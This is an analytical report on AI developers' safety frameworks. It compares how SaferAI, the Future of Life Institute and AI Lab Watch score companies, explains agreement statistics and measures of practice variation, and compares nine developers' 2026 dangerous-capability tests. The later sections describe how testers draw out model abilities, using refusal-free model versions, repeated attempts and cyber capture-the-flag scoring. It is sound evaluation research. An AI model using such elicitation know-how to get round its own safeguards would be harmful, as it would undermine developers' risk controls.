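*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers did the scoring for SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. They published the scores in December 2025 and later revised them.

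Only the framework counts as evidence. SaferAI's previous ratings also used model cards and research papers, but Stelling and colleagues dropped these because large companies publish more of them. They also argue that a good measure described in one model card is not a lasting commitment.

Each criterion receives one of seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A score of 0 means the company does not mention the matter, 50 means it gives adequate information but leaves important gaps, and 100 means its approach is exemplary. Fixed weights then combine the scores. For example, the criterion on halting development when safeguards are not ready makes up 20 percent of a group of criteria. That group makes up 65 percent of one of four dimensions, and each dimension makes up a quarter of the total, so the criterion is worth 3.25 percent of a company's score (0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25).

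One researcher gave initial scores on three of the dimensions, and another on the fourth, governance. Two others then reviewed the scores and the reasons for them, and the team revised both until little disagreement remained.

The Future of Life Institute relies on a panel instead. For its Summer 2026 index, its staff compiled evidence sheets on 37 indicators in six domains, using company documents, survey replies, news reports and test results. Seven outside experts read the sheets for the domains they knew best and gave each company one letter grade per domain. They could weigh the indicators as they liked. The Institute averaged the experts' grades to get domain scores, then averaged those to get an overall grade. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

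| Choice | Who made it | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the framework | SaferAI | Coders compare the same kind of document for every company | Good practice that a company describes elsewhere earns nothing |
| Count all public evidence and a survey | Future of Life Institute | Experts can consider what companies report doing | Companies that publish more give the experts more to credit |
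| Fix the weights | SaferAI | Anyone can recalculate the total with other weights | The total depends on weights that the researchers had to choose |
| Leave the weights open | Future of Life Institute | Experts can respond to a failing that nobody foresaw | Experts who agree on every fact can still give different grades |
| One first scorer, then reviewers | SaferAI | The same person applies a criterion to all twelve companies | Reviewers see the first score, which may sway them |
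| Several experts per domain | Future of Life Institute | No single person's view settles the grade | Readers see only the average |

Outsiders can trace a SaferAI score, which is the design's biggest advantage for a study of variation. A reader who doubts a score can look up the criterion, read the reason and dispute it. The Institute's grades are harder to examine because they average the experts' grades. A company averages a C whether two experts both give it a C or one gives it an A and the other an F. The Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their discretion and keeping their grades consistent.

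The two projects also overlap. The Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and consulted SaferAI's evidence, though its own panel did the scoring. So if both projects rate a framework poorly, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unrelated studies.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

In its revised scores, SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, with 21 percent to Google DeepMind's 20 percent. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard that Zach Stein-Perlman ran alone, put Meta far behind, with 5 percent to Google DeepMind's 21 percent.

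Most of the reversal comes from differences in what AI Lab Watch and SaferAI scored. AI Lab Watch scored companies' actions in seven categories, and under its published weights Google DeepMind finished about 16 points ahead of Meta. Risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, has a weight of 27 percent. Google DeepMind scored 29 percent in that category and Meta 1 percent, which accounts for 7.6 points of the gap. Safety research, where they scored 56 and 28 percent, accounts for another 3.9 points. Together, these two categories make up about 70 percent of the gap, and SaferAI gave companies no credit for the tests they had run or the research they had published.

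The Future of Life Institute's grades show the same effect of scope within a single project. In Summer 2026, its experts gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C- for their safety frameworks, but the overall grades across all six domains were a C and a D+. The overall gap was wider in December 2025, the month of SaferAI's first scores, when the Institute gave Google DeepMind 2.08 and Meta 1.10 on a scale where a C is worth 2 and a D is worth 1.

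The rest of the explanation is that Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI lower a company's score when its framework leaves it free to decide later. Google DeepMind did this more often in version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025. The company had previously written that it would update its safety case, the argument that a model is acceptably safe, through red-teaming and new work on threats. In version 3.0 it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". SaferAI marked the company down for this change, for replacing the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and for allowing itself to consider how much risk a release would add compared with competitors' models.

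Meta, on the other hand, had committed to "stop development" of a model if it could not reduce the risks enough. In its first version, SaferAI gave Meta 75 percent and Google DeepMind 10 percent on the criterion about halting development. That criterion is worth 3.25 percent of the total, so the difference added about 2.1 points to Meta's lead. Meta's total was 22 percent and Google DeepMind's was 20 percent, so the two would have been nearly level without it. AI Lab Watch focused mainly on what companies did, so firm wording would have helped Meta less there.

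These rankings are compatible, since a company can make firm promises but do little testing, or the reverse. But neither is precise enough to support a ranking based on a difference of one or two points. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" and described the scorecard as mostly a collection of information, though he thought the numbers were much better than nothing. According to his notice on the site, he stopped maintaining it in September 2025, so it does not cover the newer frameworks.

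SaferAI scored G42's framework after having a role in drafting it, which Stelling and colleagues disclose in two footnotes. In the first version G42 came third with 25 percent, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. People who advise on a document and later score it will probably apply the same idea of a good framework both times, so the document will tend to fit their criteria even without favouritism. The footnotes allow a careful reader to discount the score, but someone who looks only at the ranking will miss them. It would have been safer for someone outside SaferAI to score G42 as well, and to publish both results.

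### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two coders gave the same answer. It can be misleading, because coders who use one answer nearly all the time will often agree by luck. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

When the answers are simple categories, observed disagreement is the share of items on which two coders differ. Expected disagreement is the chance that two answers drawn at random from both coders' pooled answers would differ. Alpha is 1 when the coders always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as random pairs would, and negative when they agree less often than that.

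Suppose two coders, Asha and Ben, read ten system cards and record whether testers used a version of the model without refusal training. "NS" stands for "not stated".

| Card | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | NS | NS | NS | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | NS | NS | NS | NS | NS |

The two readers differ on cards 6 and 10, so the observed disagreement is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2. Their 20 answers are 9 "yes", 3 "no" and 8 "not stated". The chance of drawing two matching answers is (9 × 8 + 3 × 2 + 8 × 7) ÷ (20 × 19), which is 134 ÷ 380, or about 0.353. The expected disagreement is therefore 0.647, and alpha is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.647, or about 0.69.

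Krippendorff usually advises relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8. Asha and Ben's result is in the tentative range. Both of their disagreements involve "not stated", so they need a clearer rule for when to give a card that score.

Correcting for chance can make a large difference. Suppose Asha and Ben had both answered "yes" on eight cards, but only Asha had answered "no" on the ninth and only Ben had on the tenth. They would agree on 80 percent of the cards. But with 18 "yes" answers out of 20, the expected disagreement is only 0.19, and alpha is about −0.06. They agree often, but there is no evidence that they can recognise a "no". Some framework scores have the same weakness. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0 on committing to look for previously unknown risks, so coders could agree on most of them by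 writing zero every time.

Alpha is also unstable when there are few items. If Ben had answered "yes" on card 10, as Asha did, alpha in the original example would have risen from 0.69 to 0.84, moving the data from tentative to reliable. A study of nine developers should therefore calculate alpha over many releases and decisions, and report a margin of error.

For scores on a scale, such as SaferAI's, a version of alpha uses the squared distance between two coders' scores instead of only whether they match. A disagreement between 50 and 75 percent then lowers alpha much less than one between 0 and 90 percent.

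Neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute reports alpha or any other agreement statistic. Stelling and colleagues report little substantial disagreement, but their reviewers were responding to existing scores, so there are no two independent sets to compare. The Institute does have grades from several experts and could publish an agreement statistic without revealing who gave which grade.

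SaferAI's revision provides an indirect test of agreement, because the same criteria were scored twice. Nine of the twelve companies kept their scores on whether internal auditors check the company's handling of AI risk, but Microsoft fell from 75 to 50 percent, G42 from 50 to 25 and Google DeepMind from 25 to 10. Stelling and colleagues mention new frameworks from xAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic during the study but none from Microsoft or G42, so a change in the scoring is the likely cause of those two drops. The revisers knew the earlier scores and may have been applying a stricter rule, so the drops are weak evidence of how far two independent coders would differ, but they do show that an unchanged document's score can move by a whole step on the scale.

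Scores also depend on how a criterion is worded. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) printed an earlier set of SaferAI's scores, in which Meta received 90 percent for defining, at least in words, how much risk it would tolerate "for most risk". By December the criterion read "for all risk", and Meta received 75 percent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept the same scores. Researchers who track scores over time have to check that the criteria haven't changed, or a change of wording will look like a change at the company.

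### Quality scores and records of method

SaferAI's scores would be the wrong data for Wennberg's argument even if coders agreed on them perfectly. A quality score is a judgement of how well a company did something, whereas descriptive coding records which method it used. Wennberg counted the children whose tonsils had been removed. If he had graded each hospital's surgical policy from 0 to 100, he might have found large differences without learning whether surgeons disagreed about when to operate.

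For example, in SaferAI's first version, G42, Meta and Google DeepMind each scored 50 percent for justifying that their elicitation was thorough enough to match what an attacker might try. The equal scores don't show whether the companies use the same method. One company could allow ten attempts per question and another could train its model further on biology, and both could describe their approach about equally well.

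SaferAI designed some of its scoring rules to ignore differences in practice. A company can earn credit either by showing that its own safeguards are sufficient or by having an outside party verify them, and its score is the higher of the two results. This is fair to companies that reach the same goal by different routes, but a study of practice variation needs to record which route each company took.

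Scores can also differ even when methods are the same. Google DeepMind lost credit for changing "will" to "may", but its staff may have kept updating safety cases as before. The weaker wording matters for holding the company to its commitments, but it is not evidence that the company has changed its mind about how to test a model.

To give a quality score, a researcher first has to decide what good practice is. That is reasonable where the answer is known, as with Wennberg's effective care, and a low score then shows a failure to follow a known standard. Where nobody knows which method works best, developers score higher for agreeing with whoever wrote the scale. Two developers with opposite but equally defensible views on elicitation would get different scores, and their disagreement would look like a difference in quality.

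METR's comparison of safety policies suits the argument better because it records which elements each policy contains without scoring them. But its categories are too broad to show much about method, since two companies can both commit to full elicitation and mean different things by it. A more detailed descriptive record for Heron would read "ten attempts, most common answer counted, literature search allowed, no refusal training", while one for a rival might read "one attempt, no tools, refusal training left in". Coders should find it easier to agree on such entries, because copying a number takes less judgement than deciding whether a description is "adequate". A descriptive record cannot rank the companies, but a researcher can add a ranking later if experiments show which method brings out more of a model's ability.

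## Calculating how much practices differ when there are few developers

Once coders agree on what each document says, a researcher needs a number for how much the developers differ. Health researchers have several such measures, and they devised the later ones to account for chance. Even if every doctor followed the same rule, some districts would have more operations than others in any one year.

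### The high-low ratio and the coefficient of variation

The simplest measure is the high-low ratio, also known as the extremal quotient. If xᵢ is the rate of an operation in area i, then:

high-low ratio = largest xᵢ ÷ smallest xᵢ

The tenfold difference in tonsillectomy between Morrisville and Middlebury is a ratio of this kind. It is easy to understand, but it depends on only two areas, either of which may be a special case. *Practice variation in surgical treatment for lumbar degenerative disc disease* (van Munster, Halperin and colleagues, 2024) found a ratio of 13.5 between Dutch postcode areas for two common back operations. One area in the south-west had a very low rate, probably because its residents go to Belgium for surgery. Dividing the 95th percentile by the 5th, which leaves out the most extreme areas, reduces the ratio to 1.8.

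The ratio also tends to rise with the number of areas, since a longer list is more likely to contain an extreme rate. If the lowest rate is zero, the ratio is undefined.

The coefficient of variation uses every area:

coefficient of variation = s ÷ x̄, where s = √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² ÷ (k − 1)]

Here x̄ is the average rate, k is the number of areas, and Σ means the sum over all areas. The standard deviation, s, measures how far a typical area's rate is from the average. A coefficient of 0.5 means this distance is about half the average.

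Dividing the standard deviation by the average, which gives the coefficient of variation, matters because common procedures have larger absolute differences. *An Empirical Study of Small-Area Variation for ICD-9 Surgical Procedures* (Diehr, Cain and colleagues, 1994) reports that, of 199 categories of hospital admission in Washington State, uncomplicated childbirth had the largest standard deviation but the 18th smallest coefficient of variation.

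The coefficient's weakness is that it includes variation due to chance. A small town that expects two operations a year may easily have none or four, so a rare operation will look variable even if all doctors make decisions the same way.

### Subtracting chance

In 1982 McPherson, Wennberg and two colleagues introduced a measure that removes the part of the variation that chance would produce. They called it the systematic component of variation, or SCV:

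SCV = (1 ÷ k) × [Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² ÷ Eᵢ² − Σ (1 ÷ Eᵢ)]

Oᵢ is the observed number of operations on residents of area i. Eᵢ is the number expected if residents of each age and sex had the operation at the regional rate for their age and sex. The first sum adds the squared proportional gaps between Oᵢ and Eᵢ. The second estimates how large that total would be by chance alone. It assumes that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare, independent events. In this distribution the variance equals the expected value, so the squared proportional gap for area i would average 1 ÷ Eᵢ.

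Suppose the expected number of operations in one area is 100 and the actual number is 130. The gap is 30 percent, or 0.09 when squared. Chance accounts for 0.01 of that, which leaves 0.08. In another area, the expected number is 4 and the actual number is 6. The gap is 50 percent, or 0.25 when squared, and chance accounts for all of that.

The square root of the SCV is roughly the coefficient of variation after removing variation due to chance. Some researchers, including van Munster and colleagues, multiply the SCV by 100 and count scores below 5 as low variation and scores of 10 or more as very high. Between Dutch postcode areas, the two common back operations scored 3.9 and instrumented fusion, which joins vertebrae with implants, scored 19.9. Van Munster and colleagues had predicted this order because there is good evidence on when to perform the first two operations but little on when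 to perform fusion.

How much of the variation is due to chance depends on the size of the smallest area. Diehr and colleagues calculated this for 28 counties in Washington State. When the expected number of operations in the smallest county is one, chance typically accounts for 27 to 91 percent of the observed variation, depending on the size of the other counties. When the expected number is 1,000, chance accounts for about 1 percent at most. They recommend a formal test whenever the expected number in the smallest area is ten or fewer. They also found the SCV erratic, probably because it weights every area equally, so one unusual year in a small county can change the result.

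The empirical Bayes variance deals with this by giving less weight to areas whose counts are less reliable. It comes from a model with two levels:

Oᵢ ~ Poisson(Eᵢ × rᵢ)

log rᵢ ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

The symbol ~ means "follows this distribution". The true relative rate of area i is rᵢ, so a value of 1.2 means that its residents would have 20 percent more operations than expected in the long run. The logarithms of the true rates are assumed to follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The measure of variation is the estimate of σ², and σ² is zero if all areas have the same true rate. The weaknesses are that the logarithms may not follow a bell curve, and that few people outside statistics intuitively understand what σ² means.

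The same kind of model can improve the estimate for each area by moving unreliable rates towards the average. *Quantifying Geographic Variation in Health Care Outcomes in the United States* (Rosenberg, Kellar and colleagues, 2016) did this for small hospitals before comparing the best tenth of hospitals with the worst. The relaunched Swiss atlas does it to make the ratio between high and low rates more reliable. It divides the 80th percentile of the improved rates by the 20th, and reports the result alongside the SCV and an empirical Bayes variance (Jörg, Zufferey and colleagues, 2023, *The Swiss health care atlas*).

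### A test of the measures on 147 Spanish health areas

Ibáñez, Librero and colleagues (2009), in *Is there much variation in variation?*, compared these measures using 2002 hospital records from 147 health areas with three-quarters of Spain's population. They chose six of the 35 procedures in the Spanish atlas so that both the common and the rare procedures included some with low variation and some with high variation.

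| Procedure | Rate per 10,000 people | High-low ratio | Ratio of 95th to 5th percentile | Coefficient of variation | SCV | Empirical Bayes variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture admission | 10.57 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Appendix removal | 8.90 | 20.6 | 2.5 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Pacemaker implant | 3.77 | None, as some areas had no cases | 3.2 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
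| Hernia repair | 6.67 | None, as some areas had no cases | 4.1 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Lower limb amputation | 2.23 | 25.6 | 4.1 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Knee replacement | 7.39 | 29.1 | 5.6 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The study used a bootstrap, a method that generates many artificial data sets, to see what chance alone would produce. It drew a random count for each of the 147 areas from a Poisson distribution, as though they all had the same underlying rate, and calculated every measure from these counts. Repeating this many times gave the range of values to expect if the rates were equal. The study then resampled the real areas to find the margin of error around the real values.

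For all six procedures, the real values were above the range that chance would produce, even for hip fracture, Wennberg's baseline for agreement among doctors. With 147 areas, small differences are enough to be statistically significant, so significance alone does not distinguish the disputed operations from the undisputed ones.

Knee replacement rates varied more across areas than hip fracture rates. The systematic component of variation (SCV) was 0.25 for knee replacement (95 percent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.32) and 0.07 for hip fracture (0.06 to 0.08). The square root of the SCV gives a typical area's deviation from its expected number of cases, which was about 50 percent for knee replacement and 26 percent for hip fracture. Some of the variation in either rate may reflect real differences in illness, which the adjustment for age and sex does not remove.

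Ibáñez and colleagues also tested the measures on simulated data, where they knew the true variation. They raised the underlying rate by 20 or 60 percent in 10, 20 or 40 of the areas, for a common procedure and a rare one, and generated 2,000 data sets for each combination. Although the underlying differences were the same for both procedures, the coefficient of variation made the rare one look more variable than the common one. The chi-squared statistic, a standard test of whether counts depart from what is expected, made it look less variable. This also happened in the real data, where amputation had the lowest chi-squared value of the six procedures but an empirical Bayes variance more than twice that of hip fracture.

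Only the SCV and the empirical Bayes variance did not depend on how common the procedure was. Ibáñez and colleagues preferred the empirical Bayes variance because it had narrower margins of error, especially for the rare procedure, and so was better at detecting real differences.

### What fails to carry over to developers

A study of AI developers cannot use the two best measures. One reason is that there are only about a dozen developers, compared with 147 areas. Even 22 units can be too few. *Discontinuity of psychiatric care for patients with schizophrenia* compares how often patients dropped out of continuous care at 22 providers. Two providers had clearly more cases than expected, but a test of all 22 together could not rule out that they were alike. If the providers were alike, chance would produce differences at least this large 19 percent of the time (p = 0.19).

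Those providers each had many patients, but a developer may release only three major models in a year, which is too few to estimate reliably how often it follows a practice. If it tossed a coin before each release to decide whether to hire outside testers, there would be a one in four chance that it hired them for all three releases or for none, and so appeared to have a firm policy.

Safety practices also have no expected count to compare against. We can calculate a town's expected number of operations from the age and sex of its residents, but we don't know how many hours of red-teaming Heron, the invented model, should have had, because that is one of the things the comparison is meant to find out. The Poisson distribution doesn't help, since it describes counts of many independent events, and a release is often a single decision by one committee.

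Finally, many of the answers are not quantities. A researcher can calculate a coefficient of variation for the number of days outside testers had, but not for whether a developer filters dangerous questions, restricts access or does neither.

### Measures for categories and small groups

For answers in categories, researchers can use a diversity index:

D = 1 − Σ p_c²

Here p_c is the share of developers that gave answer c, and the sum covers all possible answers. D is the chance that two random draws from the list of developers produce different answers, if the same developer can come up twice. It is 0 when everyone agrees. Its highest possible value depends on the number of possible answers, C, so comparing questions with different numbers of answers requires a normalised form that always runs from 0 to 1:

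D* = D ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ C)

METR found that seven of twelve safety frameworks commit to full elicitation. This gives a D of 1 − (7/12)² − (5/12)², or 0.49. With two possible answers, D* is 0.97, close to the maximum. D* is 0.75 for conditions for halting deployment, which nine frameworks include, and 0 for limiting misuse after release, which all twelve include.

The index treats all differences as equally large, so a developer that allows ten attempts per question counts as equally far from one that allows eleven and one that allows a thousand. Researchers can avoid this by grouping the answers first, but the grouping then affects the result. With so few developers, each one also has a large effect on the index. If one of twelve frameworks dropped its limits on misuse, D* for that question would rise from 0 to 0.31.

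A permutation test can show whether a pattern is more than a coincidence, and it doesn't require a Poisson distribution or a large sample. The researcher shuffles the labels in every possible way and counts how often the result is a pattern at least as strong as the real one. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI single out five of their twelve companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) as leaders in model ability. These five also have the five highest scores for risk analysis. Only one of the 792 ways of choosing five companies from twelve gives this result, so it is very unlikely to be a coincidence. For risk governance, about a quarter of the 792 choices give a group that scores at least as well as the five leaders.

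A permutation test cannot explain a pattern, and with very small groups it cannot even confirm one. If a researcher compares three developers with three others, there are only 20 ways to assign the six developers to the two groups. Even the most extreme result would therefore occur by chance one time in 20, or one time in ten if the researcher did not predict which group would score higher.

### SaferAI's scores as a worked example

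SaferAI's published table is detailed enough to calculate a spread. It contains quality scores rather than records of practice, but the arithmetic would be the same for better data. The revised scores for two of the four dimensions are below. Risk governance covers who makes decisions about risk and who checks them. Risk analysis (short for "risk analysis and evaluation") covers how much risk a company accepts and which measurements would trigger safeguards.

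| Developer | Risk governance (%) | Risk analysis (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 21 |
| G42 | 38 | 18 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 28 |
| Microsoft | 25 | 13 |
| NVIDIA | 23 | 11 |
| Amazon | 21 | 16 |
| Naver | 18 | 7 |
| xAI | 16 | 21 |
| Meta | 15 | 27 |
| Google DeepMind | 12 | 21 |
| Magic | 10 | 14 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 |

For governance, the average is 22.4 and the squared distances from it add up to 1,733. Dividing by 11, one less than the number of developers, gives 157.5. The square root, 12.6, is the standard deviation, and dividing it by the average gives a coefficient of variation of 0.56. For analysis, the average is 16.8, the squared distances add up to 576, the standard deviation is 7.2 and the coefficient is 0.43. The same steps give the figures for the other two dimensions.

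| Measure | Risk governance | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Risk identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range, in percentage points | 42 | 23 | 36 | 25 |
| High-low ratio | 7.0 | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Median | 20% | 17% | 21% | 16% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 39% | 54% | 47% |
| Gap between median and ceiling, in percentage points | 55 | 22 | 33 | 31 |

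The peer ceiling is the score of an imaginary developer that adopted the best practice found at any developer on every criterion:

peer ceiling = Σ w_c × (highest s_ic)

In this formula, s_ic is the score of developer i on criterion c, w_c is the weight of that criterion, and the sum covers all the criteria in a dimension. If one company had the best score on every criterion, the ceiling would equal that company's score. For governance, the ceiling is 75 percent and the best company, Anthropic, scored 49 percent, so the strongest promises are spread across several companies. For analysis, the ceiling is 39 percent and the best company, OpenAI, scored 28 percent.

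Like the high-low ratio, the ceiling depends on extreme scores. G42 scores 90 percent for having a risk committee at management level, while the next best company scores 25 percent. G42 also has the highest score for external audits. Leaving it out would lower the governance ceiling from 75 to 70 percent.

Governance varies more than analysis on every measure in the table, but the gap between their coefficients depends heavily on including Anthropic. Without it, the coefficient falls to 0.49 for governance and rises to 0.45 for analysis.

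A permutation test confirms that the scores of twelve developers are not good evidence that governance and analysis differ in relative spread. Dividing each score by the average for its dimension gives both dimensions an average of 1. If the two dimensions were equally variable, swapping a company's two rescaled scores should make no systematic difference. In nearly half of the 4,096 ways to swap or not swap each company's scores, the difference in spread, measured by squared distances from 1, is at least as large as in the real data. The dimensions differ much more in the gap between median and ceiling, which is 55 points for one and 22 for the other.

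These coefficients are not directly comparable with the medical ones. Diehr and colleagues suggest treating anything above 0.5 as high variation, which would include governance but not analysis. But their threshold is for rates of surgery, where zero always means no operations, whereas the zero on SaferAI's scale is a convention. If every company had received ten extra points, the distances between them would be unchanged, but the coefficients would drop to 0.39 and 0.27.

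### How much spread scoring error could create

In medicine, chance decides who falls ill. SaferAI's twelve companies are not a random sample, and their documents do not vary from day to day, so the nearest equivalent is error by the coders. A researcher can estimate its effect with a simulation:

1. Assume that all the developers are identical and deserve the same score on every criterion.
2. Add random errors of the size that coders make, which a comparison of two independent coders would show.
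3. Combine the scores using the published weights, and calculate the spread.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and compare the results with the real spread.

Without such a comparison for SaferAI's scores, any error rate is a guess. Suppose every framework deserves 25 percent on every criterion, and coders give that score half the time, the next score down (10 percent) a quarter of the time, and the next score up (50 percent) a quarter of the time. In a case this simple, the effect of the errors can be calculated directly from the weights. The errors partly cancel out across the 20 governance criteria and the 15 analysis criteria.

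| | Risk governance | Risk analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation from error alone, in points | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Real standard deviation, in points | 12.6 | 7.2 |
| Typical range from error alone, in points | 12 | 14 |
| Real range, in points | 42 | 23 |
| Share of the real variance that error would explain | 9% | 34% |

Errors of this size would explain little of the variance in governance but about a third of the variance in analysis. As with the SCV, a researcher could subtract the error variance from the observed variance, which would leave coefficients of about 0.53 for governance and 0.35 for analysis.

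The peer ceiling is much more sensitive to error because it uses the highest score on each criterion, which tends to include upward errors. With twelve identical developers, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one gets 50 instead of 25 on a given criterion. The ceiling would be about 49 percent and the median about 27, a gap of 22 points between companies that do not differ. That is as large as the observed gap for analysis, though well short of the 55 points for governance. Real errors may well inflate the ceiling less, because nearly every company scores zero on many criteria, and coders rarely make mistakes when a document doesn't mention something.

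These figures also depend on the errors being independent. A coder who is impressed by a company may score it generously throughout, and then the errors add up instead of cancelling out. In the extreme case, where all the errors for a company go in the same direction, error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 14 points, which is more than the real standard deviation in either dimension.

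## A worked comparison of nine developers' risk tests in 2026

SaferAI scores companies on what they promise. The fullest single source on what they report doing is the set of risk assessment sheets behind the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index. The sheets cover one flagship model from each of nine companies and describe which dangerous abilities the company tested for, how it ran the tests, what it concluded and why. Most entries come from the companies' system cards and give page numbers, so readers can check them.

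The models are Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic), GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind), Muse Spark (Meta), Grok 4.1 (xAI), V4 (DeepSeek), GLM 5 (Z.ai), Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba Cloud) and Mistral Large 3 (Mistral). They are not perfectly matched. Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, when it released Opus 4.7. Google refers readers of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card to a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro for details of its tests, and xAI's card dates from November 2025.

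### Biological and chemical weapons

Five of the nine companies published results on biological and chemical risk.

| Developer | Main tests | How it brought out the model's ability | What it compared the model with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Red-teaming by nine biology and two chemistry experts; long virology tasks; virology questions; getting around the screening of DNA orders; biological sequence design | A version without refusal training, extended thinking, biology software and search tools | Experts and other Claude models |
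| OpenAI | Seven tests of laboratory knowledge, biochemistry, and protein and DNA design | Several attempts on some tests, and a computer and browser for the protein test | Experts on four tests, earlier GPT models, and free design software |
| Google DeepMind | Multiple-choice and open-ended questions; attack scenarios that experts designed | Deep Think, a mode that spends more computing power on each answer, and linked series of questions | What people can find on the web |
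| Meta | Fixing failed laboratory work; scientific tasks with many steps | A version without refusal training, up to ten answers per task, and biology software on some tests but no outside tools on the sensitive ones | Other models |
| xAI | Questions on general knowledge, failed experiments, scientific papers, cloning and chemistry | A version without refusal training | People and other models |

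The tests overlap more than the table suggests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all used virology questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. But xAI kept only the questions without images, so its score isn't comparable with the others.

The companies also handle refusals differently. Anthropic, Meta and xAI tested versions of their models that do not refuse, which shows what the models would have answered. On a test of practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down, OpenAI instead reported a second score that counts every refusal as correct, which shows only the most the model could have scored.

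OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with experts on three tests and used a different standard for each. On the virology questions, the standard was the median expert, who scored 22.1 percent, and GPT-5.5 did better. On 108 questions about published laboratory procedures, the standard was the consensus of 19 scientists, which scored 54 percent, and GPT-5.5 fell short. On questions about 52 unpublished procedures, the standard was the expert at the 80th percentile of a group of 12, who scored 36.4 percent. There may be a good reason for each choice, but a headline such as "better than experts" would depend on which standard OpenAI had used.

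Outside groups also tested GPT-5.5. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions between 2 and 9 April 2026. On SecureBio's own tests of expert knowledge, the later version outscored every human expert. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found no broad increase in dangerous biological ability over a version of GPT-5 without refusal training. These findings are compatible because SecureBio compared the model with people and CAISI compared it with an older model. Someone who read only one of them could still get the wrong impression.

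OpenAI's reporting has improved in one respect. Reed and colleagues found that none of three model reports from 2025 specified which results would have changed the company's conclusion. OpenAI listed several in the GPT-5.5 card. It would have investigated further if the biochemistry score had risen 30 percentage points over the previous model's, and the score rose 1.35 points. In another test, the model had to pick the one working protein from five candidates. OpenAI set 50 percent as the level of concern, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 percent.

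The five companies' verdicts fall into three groups, and the four silent companies make up a fourth.

| Verdict on biological and chemical risk | Developers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The model requires safeguards | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta | 3 |
| The model is below the threshold | Google DeepMind | 1 |
| Results published, but no risk tier assigned | xAI | 1 |
| Nothing reported | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | 4 |

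OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 in its "High" tier, below "Critical", because the model beat experts on some knowledge tests but did poorly at biological design. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 had crossed CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, and applied the safeguards anyway. It was more confident that the model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute substantially to an attack, and called the model "high risk" until safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

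Google judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro gives accurate and actionable information, but that its instructions for the critical stages are not novel or complete enough to help an attacker significantly. Anthropic's experts likewise found Opus 4.7's laboratory protocols too shallow. The models may differ in ability, but the companies also treat doubt differently, so two companies with identical test results could reach opposite verdicts. Anthropic and Meta added safeguards because they could not show that their models were safe without them, while Google held that its model was not capable enough to reach the risk threshold.

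### Cyberattacks and the number of attempts

Many cyber tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The score depends heavily on how many attempts the model gets. If it solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Testers call this measure pass@k. The table applies the formula to a task that a model solves one time in ten, using rules the developers reported in 2026.

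| Developer and test | Attempts that can earn a pass | Chance of a pass on this task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, attacks on web applications | 1, averaged over 3 runs | 10% |
| OpenAI, professional capture the flag | 12 | 72% |
| OpenAI, simulated networks | 16 | 81% |
| Meta, capture the flag | From 1 to 30, reported separately | 10% to 96% |

Real results show the same effect. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7 percent on a set of expert-level tasks with one attempt and 90.5 percent with five. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.5 could solve 7 of 11 long attack scenarios (64 percent), but its average success rate was only 26 percent.

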